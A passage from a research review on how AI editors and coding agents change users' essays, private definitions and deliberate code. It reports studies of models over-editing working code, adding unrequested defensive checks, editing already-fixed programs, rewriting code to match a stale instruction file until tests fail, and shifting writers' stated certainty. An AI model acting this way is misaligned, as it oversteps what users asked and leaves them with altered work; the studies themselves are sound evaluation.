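Pronouns fall sharply in every column, but the models differ in how they changed expressions of certainty. Gemini removed about half of both the hedges and the boosters, whereas DeepSeek added a few hedges. GPT-4o's average for hedges almost matches the students', but this doesn't show that it left their hedges alone, because it could have deleted one student's "maybe" and inserted a "may" elsewhere without changing the average.

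The prompt probably explains part of this, because it specified the standards of "elite American/British academic discourse," a style that tends to avoid "you." The paper acknowledges the problem.

It also concludes that the models kept the essays' core propositions, but it bases this on excerpts, and one of them is evidence against it. A student wrote, "I hate them who smoke at the restaurant," and added that smoking harms everyone. GPT-4o's version dropped the hatred and described secondhand smoke as "universally acknowledged as a severe health hazard." This keeps the claim of harm but adds that everyone acknowledges it, which the student never said.

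### Does the meaning survive?

Other researchers find that models change style and leave content largely alone. The study of 880,000 texts described in the previous section is the main example. In its full version, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, conclude from the high similarity scores, most of them above 0.95, that polishing retains "core content." Each score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b,

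similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which equals 1 when they point in exactly the same direction.

Both teams used embeddings. Abdulhai and colleagues asked whether models moved essays further than the writers did, and Sourati and colleagues asked whether a rewrite stayed close to its original. Both could be right, since a rewrite can stay close and still move further than the writer would have moved it. Neither result shows whether the writer's claim survived. A score of 0.95 is hard to interpret without knowing what the same rewrite would score with its conclusion reversed, which may be nearly as high.

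Another result from Sourati and colleagues suggests that rewriting changed something political. After GPT-3.5 rewrote texts by authors of known party affiliation, classifiers more often labeled Republican authors as Democrats. The classifiers may have been responding to vocabulary rather than opinions, so this doesn't prove that the texts' stance changed, but a high similarity score evidently didn't rule out a shift in the party labels.

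Sentence counts are even more reassuring. Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, asked models to improve arguments, including the same student essays about self-driving cars. On the first drafts, a Llama model merged sentences an average of 5.5 times per essay but added or deleted a whole sentence less than once. Ratings of persuasiveness and coherence rose, so by these measures the models were tidying the essays. However, the method matches each new sentence to an old one, so it would probably count the sentence with its benefits and drawbacks swapped as an ordinary rephrasing.

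Asking another model to check the meaning may not catch such changes either. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, altered one word in each of 80 passages, turning "often" into "always" or "roughly" into "exactly." Four models judged whether each passage still meant the same. When nothing else had changed, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages. When a model had also reworded the rest of the passage, DeepSeek approved 60 of 77. The other three judges' approval rates rose by 23 to 35 percentage points. In one case, DeepSeek's response identified the change from "often" to "always" but classed it as minor and approved the passage. The rewording sometimes changed other claims as well, which gave the judges more reason to reject those passages.

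The effect of polishing also depends on the model. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, had four open models polish everyday messages. Qwen3-14B changed 10% of the words and kept nearly all the signals of hostility and rudeness. Llama-3.1-8B changed 36% of the words and kept 42% of the hostility signal, measured by how well a trained classifier could still rank the messages, but topic and positive or negative sentiment survived almost intact. A researcher who tested only Qwen3-14B, or looked only at topic and sentiment, would have concluded that polishing was harmless. In one message, Llama replaced a prediction that "some drunk moron" would start another incident soon with a remark that another was only a matter of time, which kept the subject but removed the blame.

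The studies also seem to disagree about the direction of change. The heavy users' essays became more neutral, which fits the common complaint that models hedge everything. But *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse for scientific and medical sentences. When five models paraphrased scientific findings, between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases changed the degree of certainty. Across the rewriting tasks, most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. A model judged the certainty, and it agreed with the average human judgment better than individual people did, though people agreed only weakly with one another.

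Models may pull claims toward a usual level of confidence, which would explain why a cautious radiology report becomes surer and a bold opinion becomes milder. No study here tests this explanation. A test would have models edit bold and tentative versions of the same claims under the same prompt. If the explanation is right, a model editing the essay about debt might soften its unhedged thesis and also cut the "perhaps" from a carefully limited claim.

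The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that models usually keep the topic and most of the points, but sometimes change the writer's stated confidence in them or which side they support. Those two features are often what make an argument unorthodox.

### What a request to edit allows

If a user asks an assistant to proofread an essay about friendship or fix its grammar, the assistant may change only the wording. "Get this ready to post" allows a little more, such as smoothing a clumsy transition, but the assistant still may not change the writer's views on friendship.

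If the user asks for a better or more convincing essay, the assistant may also strengthen the argument. It can reorder the points, sharpen the example of the airport ride or answer an obvious objection. Raising an objection supports the thesis if the essay answers it well, but otherwise softens the claim. The assistant should flag any evidence it adds, because readers will expect the writer to know where it came from.

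None of these requests gives the assistant permission to hedge the thesis. An assistant that thinks "never" goes too far can leave the word in place and mention the concern in one line outside the essay. A misreported survey figure is different, since the writer's authority over the thesis doesn't extend to the facts. Users can also ask for a more cautious essay, sometimes indirectly. A student who wants academic English has invited some changes of tone, but a polite essay can still have a firm conclusion.

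An assistant should replace an essay's conclusion only when the user explicitly asks for that, such as by requesting the case against the essay. The hard cases arise when the user wants a clear thesis and the draft supports more than one. GPT-5-mini should have asked the student who was wary of self-driving cars whether that meant keeping them off the roads or introducing them carefully, since the student could have answered in a sentence.

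## What models do to a user's own terms

An assistant can change an essay's argument by changing what one word means, even if it leaves every sentence in place. If the essay defines "debt" to include favors, the assistant has to notice that definition and use it instead of the usual one until the work is finished.

Suppose the user, who counts favors as debt, asks for a new section that adds up what a typical person owes. The assistant may replace "debt" with the standard phrase "debts and obligations," which separates two things the user has joined. It may keep the word but reason with the ordinary sense, adding up mortgages and credit cards and leaving out rides to the airport. Or it may count the rides at first and then gradually return to the ordinary sense, so that by the fourth page a person "free of debt" is someone with no loans. The second error is the hardest to catch because the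 word still appears everywhere the user would expect it.

### Following a stated definition

Redefine, a winning task in the Inverse Scaling Prize, tests whether a model can override the usual meaning of a symbol or word. A typical item tells the model to redefine π as 462 and asks for the first digit of π. The model chooses between 4, which fits the new definition, and 3, which fits the old one. According to the contest's second-round announcement, *Inverse Scaling Prize*, the final version also gives some words the opposite of their usual meaning. People who checked a sample of the 1,244 items always agreed with the intended answer. McKenzie and colleagues found that the largest model in every family did worse than the smallest, and that over half of the families ended up at or below chance.

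Those results no longer describe the best models. Wu and Xiao (2026) ran the same items on newer models in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*. GPT-6-astra followed the new definition 99.8% of the time and GPT-5.6-terra 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only 63.0%. Without the redefinition, both GPT models gave the usual meaning on about 98% of items, so the redefinition did change their answers.

Early models also failed at a version of this task in code. In Python, a programmer can swap the names of two built-in functions, such as `len`, which measures length, and `print`, which displays a result. Displaying the length of `x` then requires writing `len(print(x))`. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) placed such a swap before 1,000 functions from public projects and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the correct code and to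 code that ignored the swap. Every model assigned a higher probability to the wrong code every time, and in some families the gap grew with model size. When chat models had to pick the correct program from a pair, Anthropic's succeeded 10% to 18% of the time and OpenAI's less than 4%.

The original programmer had published the wrong code in each pair, so some models may have favored it because they had seen it in training. The trend with size also doesn't hold everywhere. *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that larger Qwen models were often better at adapting when a familiar programming task changed, although some of the problem remained on the harder of its two test sets.

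### Old reasoning under a new word

In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) tested how well models apply a redefinition as questions get harder. They gave new values to 15 constants, such as π and the speed of light, and to units such as the minute, and then questioned 19 models. The easiest questions asked for the first digit of the new value, the next for simple arithmetic such as π times 3, and the hardest for a quantity that depends on the constant without mentioning it, such as the Earth's surface area. They called an answer "anchored" if the model gave the answer that was correct before the redefinition.

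On the hardest questions, larger models anchored more. In one condition, the prompt replaced each constant with a very different one (π became Planck's constant, for example) and the model chose from a list of answers. The smallest Llama model anchored on 3 of the 15 constants, the middle one on 11 and the largest on 14. When the models had to write their own answers, the counts were 3, 5 and 8. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't solve the problem, though worked examples often reduced it. Anchoring was less common with units than with constants.

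The hardest questions are flawed, however, because redefining π doesn't change the size of the Earth. A model that gives the ordinary surface area has arguably answered correctly. The two easier kinds of question don't have this flaw. On those, the largest Llama never anchored when it wrote its own answers and the constants had absurd values, such as −10 for π. But Mistral's largest model still gave the old first digit for 5 of the 15 constants in that condition, so the flaw can't explain all the anchoring.

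The same distinction matters for the essay on debt, whose writer counts favors, such as a ride to the airport, as debts. If the survey the essay cites asked only about money, its figures don't include favors. An assistant that follows the writer's definition should still describe those figures as money owed, and it needs another source, or an honest guess, for the favors.

Boolean logic provides a cleaner example of a model reasoning with the old sense. Letters there stand for true or false, AB normally means "A and B," and A + B means "A or B." Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Ignore Definitions*, told models that AB would mean A + B, and asked them to simplify AB + A′B, where A′ is "not A." Under the new definition the expression becomes

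(A + B) + (A′ + B)

which is always true, because either A or its opposite holds. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both answered B, which is correct under the usual meaning. Someone who had skipped the definition would find nothing wrong with the algebra.

Claude Haiku 4.5 handled that prompt correctly but rejected the definition in another, which described a "NAND gate" as a component that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. That is an AND gate, and Claude used the standard meaning of NAND instead. A careful engineer might also have suspected a mistake, so it would probably have been better to ask. Of the seven prompts that redefined something, Claude and ChatGPT each got six right and Gemini got five. These results show that the failure still happens, but seven prompts are far too few to estimate how often.

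The old sense can also influence a model that gets the answer right. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured this in 11 open models, none larger than about nine billion parameters. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor." The right answer is "forest," but the usual sense of "doctor" favors "hospital." A control prompt gives the same definition to a word with weaker associations, such as "class." For each prompt, Wang calculated

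S = log P(forest) − log P(hospital)

and called the drop in S from the control to the "doctor" prompt interference. In one Gemma model, S fell from 16.78 to 8.03. Even the lower figure makes "forest" about 3,000 times as likely as "hospital," so a test that counted right answers would have missed the effect. Average interference was positive in all 11 models. Except where a word was redefined as its opposite, interference was larger when the model's ordinary preference for the familiar answer was stronger. "Debt" has strong associations with banks and interest, so it is probably a harder word to redefine than most.

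### Definitions that go unnoticed

A model can't follow a definition it hasn't been given. If the user pastes in only the fourth page of the essay and the definition is on the first, "debt" looks like an ordinary word. Wu and Xiao tested this with questions about the invented vocabularies of a trading desk and a restaurant group. Without the definitions, GPT-6-astra, which had followed nearly every stated redefinition, got 36.5% of the questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 12.7% for made-up words and 4.2% for words used normally. One likely reason for the gap between redefined and made-up words is that a made-up word at least shows that a definition is missing.

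The models gave little sign of these errors. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 questions wrong, and on 93 of them it repeated the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts. On redefined common words, its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones. Supplying the original definitions raised its accuracy from 70% to 97%, but asking it to write its own definitions before answering raised it only to 71%. The questions were also written by models, and when a researcher checked 27 from across the study, 14 had faulty or poorly supported answers. That sample deliberately included many disputed questions, and removing the 14 barely affected the main results.

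Models can also overlook a definition they have been given if it looks like the familiar one. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes tests in which models had to spot altered definitions. One alteration removed the words "between the user and the system" from a definition of "conversational," and every model missed it. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted an altered definition that at least one simpler model rejected. The paper suggests that the reasoning models' broader knowledge let them fill in the missing part. If so, models may overlook a slight change to an ordinary meaning, such as extending "debt" to include favors, more easily than a bizarre one.

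### Drifting back

Later text can undo a definition that a model has already followed. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) tested 870 pairs of words by telling a Qwen model to treat one word as if it meant the other. If "letter" means "mouse," for example, then "The cat chased the tiny gray" should end in "letter." On average, the instruction raised the probability of such endings from 0% to 59%. When the researchers then inserted one ordinary sentence before the incomplete one, such as "The mouse eats crumbs," "mouse" again became the more probable ending.

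The essay could easily contain a sentence like that. If the writer calls a ride "a favor" once, perhaps to avoid repeating "debt," a model may infer that favors and debts are separate after all. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment used a single model and replaced each word's meaning entirely, while the writer only widens the meaning of one word.

Long conversations give a model more chances to drift from a user's instructions. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), a small Llama model began to exceed a word limit on its second turn, as conflicting requests about style accumulated. A reminder on the fourth turn brought it back under the limit, and GPT-4.1 never exceeded it. *DIAL* (2026) reports that the effect of a method for steering a model's internal activity toward a chosen concept also faded over ten turns, though training on longer conversations reduced the fading.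 Neither paper tested a private definition, but a user can restate one in a single line at the start of each new section.

### Pronouns and names

Some people also choose the words used to refer to them, such as the neopronouns "xe" or "ze" in place of "he," "she" or "they." A writer has good reason to expect an assistant to keep these pronouns, since changing them misdescribes a person.

*MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023) tested whether models use a person's stated pronouns. Each prompt gave the pronouns and left a blank for the model to fill. For instance, a model told that Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself had to complete a sentence about Aamari's book signing with "xyr." The models, all small by current standards, were right 75.9% of the time for "he" and "she," 34.2% for singular "they," and 7.7% for neopronouns. With up to 20 worked examples in the prompt, the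 best result for neopronouns reached 64.7%. The low scores for neopronouns are likely due to their rarity in training text. In one collection, masculine pronouns appeared 220 times as often as the "xe" forms. Models handled "they" and neopronouns best with gender-neutral names.

*Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested five newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and found notable improvements over older ones, especially for "he," "she" and "they," but inconsistent results for neopronouns. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) likewise found that larger assistants used the right pronouns more often but were still much less accurate with neopronouns. Models tended to replace "xe" and "ze" with "she," and often replaced "ae," "co" and "thon" with "he." They used "they" instead less often than the researchers expected, although it would at least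 have avoided assigning the person a gender.

Tang and colleagues also asked models to infer a person's gender from a sentence such as "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often." They count "non-binary" as the right answer, but Hossain and colleagues warn that pronouns don't reveal anyone's gender identity. An assistant editing a profile of Alex only has to keep writing "xe," so it doesn't need to guess Alex's gender.

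Both benchmarks include names in their test sentences but don't check whether a model preserves a name someone has chosen. The same principle should apply to those names. The writer bell hooks spelled her name in lower case, and an assistant that capitalizes it has changed her name, however it edits the rest of the page.

### Glossaries

Translators protect special terms by agreeing with the client, before starting, on a glossary that pairs each term with its approved translation and sometimes lists words to avoid. Many machine translation systems accept such a glossary as terminology constraints. Some force the approved word into the output as they generate it, which guarantees that it appears but can leave it in the wrong grammatical form. Others are trained to use approved translations placed next to the terms in the input. This usually produces smoother sentences, but the system may not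 use the approved word. Afterward, a program can check that each glossary term in the original has its approved translation in the output.

Translating the essay on debt into German shows why the writer should help with the glossary. The usual word for money debts, "Schulden," doesn't naturally cover a ride to the airport. "Schuld" can cover being in someone's debt more broadly, but it also means guilt. If the translator uses whichever word sounds natural in each place, the writer's single idea will be split in two. Using "Schuld" throughout will make friendship sound guiltier than the writer may want.

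The same method works within one language. In a glossary entry for the essay, the user might define "debt" as anything one person owes another, including favors, instruct the assistant not to substitute "obligation," and note that the survey figures cover only money. The user can include the entry with every request, so the assistant has the definition even without the first page.

Users should define their terms in their own words. Wu and Xiao tested a model on questions about the jargon of online communities. Giving it the communities' own definitions corrected 243 of its errors and made 9 right answers wrong, while definitions reworded by a model corrected 171 and made 58 wrong. The comparison slightly favors the original definitions, because the models that wrote the questions had seen the originals. The way a prompt presents a definition also matters. In Wang's experiment, average interference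 was 2.06 when the prompt presented the new meaning as a glossary entry and 3.15 when it was presented as the rule of a game.

Even with a glossary, the result still needs checking. In experiments at Caltech on using models to label data, improved prompts corrected only 34.8% of the models' initial mistakes, and rarely those the models had made confidently. In the essay, a search for "obligation" will find places where the model used it to replace "debt". To find reasoning that still relies on the old sense of "debt", someone has to read each sentence containing the word and ask whether it is still true of a ride to the airport.

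### When to flag a private term

An assistant should normally keep a user's private term without comment, particularly if the essay defines it early and uses it consistently. Flagging the term is useful if readers are likely to misunderstand it. If an essay uses "debt" to include favors in the second paragraph but doesn't define it until the sixth, the assistant can suggest moving the definition up. A title such as "Everyone you love is in debt" may also need reconsidering, because many people will see it without reading the essay.

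An assistant has more reason to flag a user's own term when the term also has a legal or technical meaning. One contract in Wu and Xiao's study uses "Trademarks" only for the names listed in an exhibit, and another clause requires a distributor to report unauthorized use of the Trademarks. Someone reading that clause alone would think the duty covered similar names that aren't on the list. Contracts often define words this way, and lawyers know to look for the definitions. But if two friends borrowed the essay's language for a written loan agreement, a clause about "all outstanding debts" could start an argument over whether three airport rides are included. The assistant should mention this risk even if the user has defined the word clearly, because the other friend may later read it in the usual sense.

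A private term can also hide a step in an argument. One test is to replace the word with its definition, or with each of the things it covers. "Friends should never fully settle their debts" is fairly easy to accept when the debts are rides and dinners. When the debt is a $5,000 loan, many readers will think the friend should pay it back. There may be a good reason to treat the two alike, but calling both "debts" isn't one. The assistant should keep the word but, as with any problem it sees, tell the writer that the thesis needs a reason that works for loans as well as favors.

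## What models do to unusual code

If an assistant misreads "debt," a patient reader can still work out what the essay means. But a computer runs the script as written, so an agent that trims the seven retries can break the download.

Odd code can be right for reasons other than taste. The seven retries may be a workaround for a server the programmer can't change. Other strange numbers, such as a delay of 340 milliseconds, come from testing. Some code is clumsy because an older program depends on the format of its output. The oddity may also be a house convention. The developers of VS Code, a popular code editor, write `event => ...` where many projects put parentheses around `event`. *ContextCov* (2026) uses this as an example of a rule that a coding agent may break, because the version with parentheses is common in the code models learn from.

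Code rarely records why it was written in an unusual way. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Precedent or Intent?* that a programmer may have chosen a long if/else chain over a lookup table because of a past requirement or just from preference. The makers of coding agents know that changing such code is risky. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, finds that nearly all have standing instructions against unrequested changes. The bluntest is in Mistral's agent, Vibe: "Redundant-looking code may be load-bearing."

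### How programmers mark a choice

A comment beside the seven could explain it, but a test protects it better. The programmer could write one with a fake server that responds only on the sixth attempt, so the test would fail if anyone lowered the number to three.

The decision to suppress a warning can be based on a mistake. In *Quieting the Static*, Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023) examined 1,425 open-source Java projects that suppressed warnings from two code-checking tools. They found that some of the suppressions were due to misleading suggestions and incorrect assumptions.

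Teams can also write their conventions in a project instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the coding agent reads at the start of every session. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), 74.4% of the open-source projects with such instructions include at least one rule on code conventions or quality. These files suit project-wide rules. Few teams would add a line to explain one odd constant, so that explanation belongs in a code comment.

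### Four hundred bugs with a known repair

To measure over-editing in code, researchers need to know how much change a task requires, so Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, broke working code themselves. They took 400 short Python problems with known solutions, averaging about ten lines, and used a program to make one or two small changes to each, such as turning `<` into `<=`, reversing a sort or raising a number by one. They kept a problem only if the changed code failed its tests. The smallest repair is to undo what the program did. Half of these repairs change a single token (a name, number, operator or punctuation mark), and none change more than two lines.

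Let d(X, Y) be the number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn X into Y, divided by the token count of the longer one. If C is the broken function, G the smallest repair and M the model's repair, the excess edit distance is

excess(M) = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Suppose a broken function has 50 tokens and the smallest repair replaces one of them. That repair scores 1/50 = 0.02. A model that fixes the bug by replacing 15 tokens with 15 others scores 15/50 = 0.30, an excess of 0.28. The researchers counted only repairs that passed the tests, because a model that returned the broken function unchanged would otherwise look very faithful.

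One evaluation stripped out comments and formatting before comparing two functions. This keeps a model from losing points over a line break, but a model could also delete every comment in a function and still get a perfect score. That is a serious flaw when measuring whether models preserve deliberate departures, because a comment is often the only sign that a strange line is intentional.

In the paper's main example, changing one line corrects an off-by-one error. GPT-5.4 instead deleted five lines and added 60. Its new code checks the input, converts data types, masks missing values and resamples a curve, and it passes the same five tests as the one-line repair. The researchers gave this function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60, depending on the model.

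The measure matches programmers' preferences. Three developers with five to ten years of experience compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which models wrote them. Where a majority had a preference, they found the repair with the lower excess easier to review in 94.8% of cases and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. A second measure, which tracks how much branching and nesting a repair adds, matched their preferences only about 70% of the time.

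A high excess score doesn't always mean that a repair contains unnecessary edits. In a separate check of 100 high-scoring repairs, a reviewer found unnecessary edits in 79, found a legitimate alternative fix in 17, and couldn't decide about the other four.

### Which models over-edit

The table shows six of the models, run without extended reasoning. The first two columns of figures are for a plain request to fix the function, and the last two are for the same request with a preservation instruction.

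| Model | Passed | Excess | Passed, with instruction | Excess, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.070 | 93.2% | 0.056 |
| GLM 5 | 84.0% | 0.097 | 88.2% | 0.041 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.0% | 0.129 | 88.0% | 0.082 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 0.275 | 77.0% | 0.210 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.299 | 83.5% | 0.157 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 0.327 | 78.2% | 0.285 |

A model can be good at fixing bugs and still over-edit. GPT-5.5 passed nearly as often as GLM 5, but its excess editing under the plain request was three times as high. Opus 4.7 had the best pass rate in the table and the smallest edits under the plain request, so fixing bugs doesn't conflict with keeping edits small.

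Extra reasoning had mixed effects. With the plain request, it slightly reduced unnecessary edits for most of the models compared, but slightly increased them for Opus 4.7 and led GPT-5.5 to add more branching. With the preservation instruction, it made Grok 4.3's edits smaller and DeepSeek V3.2's larger. Larger models didn't always edit less, either. In a family of Qwen coding models, the larger ones generally fixed more bugs, but excess editing rose from 0.108 for the 14-billion-parameter model to 0.127 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

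Most of the extra changes went well beyond style. GPT-5.5 classified 530 working repairs from five models, all with high excess. It found that 64.2% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63.2% solved the task again in a new way instead of patching the code. It also found that 34.7% changed what the function outputs or what else it affects, which is more worrying for anyone who needs compatibility. In one case, GPT-5.5 repaired a function that logs processor use and changed its output from one record per line to a single block. The tests passed, but a program that read the old log line by line could have stopped working.

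### One added clause

The plain request in these tests ended with "Fix and complete my function," and the other version added a preservation instruction, "but keep as much of the original code as possible." Across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, this instruction cut the mean excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the pass rate from 81.5% to 83.7%. The excess fell in all 50 combinations, and the pass rate rose in 40.

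In a function of 110 tokens, the average in this benchmark, unneeded token changes fall from roughly 21 to 14. That is a useful reduction for ten added words, but two thirds of the excess remains. Stricter wording reduced it further. For Qwen3-14B, the clause lowered the excess from 0.123 to 0.074, while a limit of three lines lowered it to 0.024 but led to slightly fewer correct repairs. Such a limit suits a one-line bug but would hinder a larger job. Zhu, Lim and Kan also trained small models to make smaller edits, but most users can only change the prompt.

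### Necessary edits and fixed bugs

The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) measures edit precision and bug recall separately, whereas a pass rate combines them. Its test programs contain one to four single-line bugs, which models planted in working code. Edit precision is the share of the tested model's edited lines that a correct fix needed, and bug recall is the share of the bugs that it fixed. If a program has two one-line bugs and a model fixes both while editing ten lines, its recall is 2/2 and its precision is 2/10. The scoring allows up to two extra lines per bug if the model's own fix depends on them.

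All nine models had instructions to make minimal edits. GPT-5.1-Codex still had a pass rate of 76.1% but a precision of 39.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking had a pass rate of 79.0% but a precision of 45.0%. On average, more than half of the lines these two models edited were either unnecessary or part of a fix that didn't work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about as often as GPT-5.1-Codex, with a precision of 71.8%.

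These scores overstate the problem for ordinary bugs, because the test excluded 1,838 programs that at least seven of the nine models had repaired perfectly. But the models did much worse without the instruction. In a smaller test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision dropped by 40 points and GPT-5.1-Codex's fell below 20%.

Letting models see the test results and try again raised their pass rates but not their precision. Even Claude Code, a complete coding agent, reached only about 50% precision. Newer models do better, though unevenly. On a harder set with longer bugs, GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 84.3% and precision of 60.9%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had a pass rate of 85.1% and precision of 77.8%. Opus 4.7 matched Gemini's precision with a lower pass rate. GPT-5.5 over-edited more than Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro on both benchmarks, but the benchmarks share one source of problems and so aren't fully independent.

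### Changes that no test catches

Extra checks can introduce errors, and *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) describes one case. A Java program that decodes position messages needed one check that enough data remained before it read a status code. A model added six checks in four places. One skips the time field when only two or three bytes are left, so the program reads part of the time as the status and records a wrong position. The tests pass because none covers an incomplete message. The original code lacked some of the usual precautions, but it didn't need them all, because valid messages always contain certain fields.

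Developers dislike unnecessary defensive steps even when nothing breaks. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) reports that they would have accepted an agent's work unchanged in 38% of cases when it included such steps, and in 78% when it didn't.

A request can also lead an agent to change code that has nothing wrong with it. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 real bug reports after applying the official fix for each bug, so the right response was to leave the program alone. The agents changed it in 35% to 65% of cases, often after finding that the bug was already gone.

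The wording of the prompt greatly affected how often GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone. It did so 60.5% of the time by default, 88.5% when told to reproduce the bug first and then either fix it or stop, and 47.5% when told to reproduce the bug with no mention of stopping. But the prompt that allowed stopping also made the model less likely to edit code that still needed a fix. In cases where an earlier patch had fixed a bug incorrectly or only in part, all of which needed an edit, the model edited the code 6.4% of the time with that prompt, down from about 23%.

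When a user complains that the download script "seems broken", the agent may be just as ready to act. It looks for something to fix, and an unexplained seven is easy to mistake for the fault.

An agent may make an unnecessary change without having judged the original code to be wrong. *TRIM* (2026) reports that agents often try several edits while looking for a fix and leave the failed attempts in the final version. If an agent's patch changes the seven, the change may be left over from one of those attempts.

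### Leaving too much alone

Agents also preserve user edits when they shouldn't. In SWE-Touch, a benchmark that Tan and colleagues built by planting conflicting user edits, agents often kept the edit and failed the task. The researchers audited the runs in which an agent failed a task it had solved without the edit.

The models failed in different ways. DeepSeek V4 Pro and two MiniMax models kept the user's edit in more than 70% of their audited failures. Claude Opus 4.8 kept it in 17.2% and replaced it with something also wrong in 37.9%. Telling the models to respect the user's code would probably make the first three models worse and do little for Opus.

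Conflicting edits lowered the average success rate of seven models by 7.2 points. When the researchers instead planted small edits that fitted the task without completing it, the same models' average changed by only 0.1 points, so the interruption itself didn't cause the loss. Announcing a conflicting edit didn't reliably help. MiniMax M2.7 lost 9.5 points when the edit appeared silently and 12 when a message came with it.

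The researchers kept a conflicting edit only if the correct repair still failed when combined with it, so every conflicting edit in the experiment was wrong. An agent that overruled all of them would always have been right. The experiment therefore can't show how agents treat a user's edit that looks wrong but is correct.

Agents have trouble with deletion more generally. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) finds that when a change required removing a line, models usually edited the right file but removed the exact line only 44.6% to 51.6% of the time. Even when shown which lines to target, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 19.5% of the tasks, now mostly by deleting too much or adding code. *RepoClean* (2026) tests something closer to the judgment that unusual code requires. In its 200 tasks, an agent must work out which old code in a project is obsolete and which the project still needs. Agents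 sometimes misjudged this, and their own tests could reinforce the mistake.

### House conventions and written rules

The best results for recent models concern house conventions. Zhu, Xu and colleagues tested four agents, using models including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on six choices where either option works, such as storing an ID as a number or as text. With no example to follow, the agents nearly always made the same choice. When all six existing files used the opposite option, the agents followed the files in 359 of 360 runs.

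The request had told the agents to follow the existing conventions, which makes this less surprising. But they did almost as well in real projects without that instruction. They matched the nearby code's way of handling errors in all 945 working solutions that the researchers could classify, and its way of packaging responses in 355 of 417. Current agents can evidently write new code in a style they wouldn't have chosen, if that style is uniform.

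Agents followed an unusual style less reliably when nearby files were mixed. They adopted the less usual option 21% of the time when one of the three most closely related files used it, 49% when two did, and 96% when all three did. Three files in a different part of the project had almost no influence, with agents adopting the option 4% of the time. Following the majority is often sensible when writing a new file, but it would be a poor guide to editing the one file that differs, whose author may have had a reason that didn't apply to the other two.

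Agents give written rules even more weight than code, which causes problems when the rules are out of date. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another. They asked Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, to add a feature. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex also rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

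This is the clearest evidence here of a late-2026 model undoing working code, but it doesn't show that the model prefers the usual form. Each convention appeared on both sides of the conflict, so the agents were following the user's instruction file, not their own preferences. Xu and Wu prevented the rewrites by adding one sentence to that file, telling the agent that existing code takes precedence over documentation and to report any inconsistency. The agents then followed the code in 91.4% of their choices, reported the conflicts in every run and rewrote nothing. The sentence would have the wrong effect in a project where the file is current and the code needs to change, a case the study didn't include.

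### The missing test

None of these benchmarks tests whether a model can recognize an intentional oddity. In the two debugging benchmarks, the code a model should preserve is ordinary, and the strange code in the function is usually the bug. Some of the bugs Zhu, Lim and Kan planted are numbers that are off by one. A model that changed every strange-looking token to the usual one and left everything else alone would do well on such a test, but it would also cut the seven retries to three.

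In 2023, Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested models on deliberately odd code with swapped Python functions, but a line just above each function showed the swap, and the models had to continue the code rather than edit it. Two newer benchmarks could supply parts of a better test. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) collects design decisions from code reviews, with developers' reasons for them, and evaluates whether agents' fixes comply with those decisions. *Harness-IF* (2026) labels its rules by whether they go against what models do unprompted, which would let researchers compare unusual rules with familiar ones. In both benchmarks, someone has already put the decision into words. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that also infers unwritten conventions from a project's code and records any exceptions, so an agent could learn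 that one file is allowed to differ.

*Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), a single case study, is the most direct evidence on choices that nobody has written down. An agent moving an old business system to new code carried over the rules that the old code stated as explicit checks. But it missed rules hidden in optional settings and search filters, including one that stopped users from deleting certain default codes. The study advises developers to state important restrictions explicitly so that the agent doesn't have to infer them. In the download script, one comment beside the seven would be enough.

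## Where deference ends and sycophancy begins

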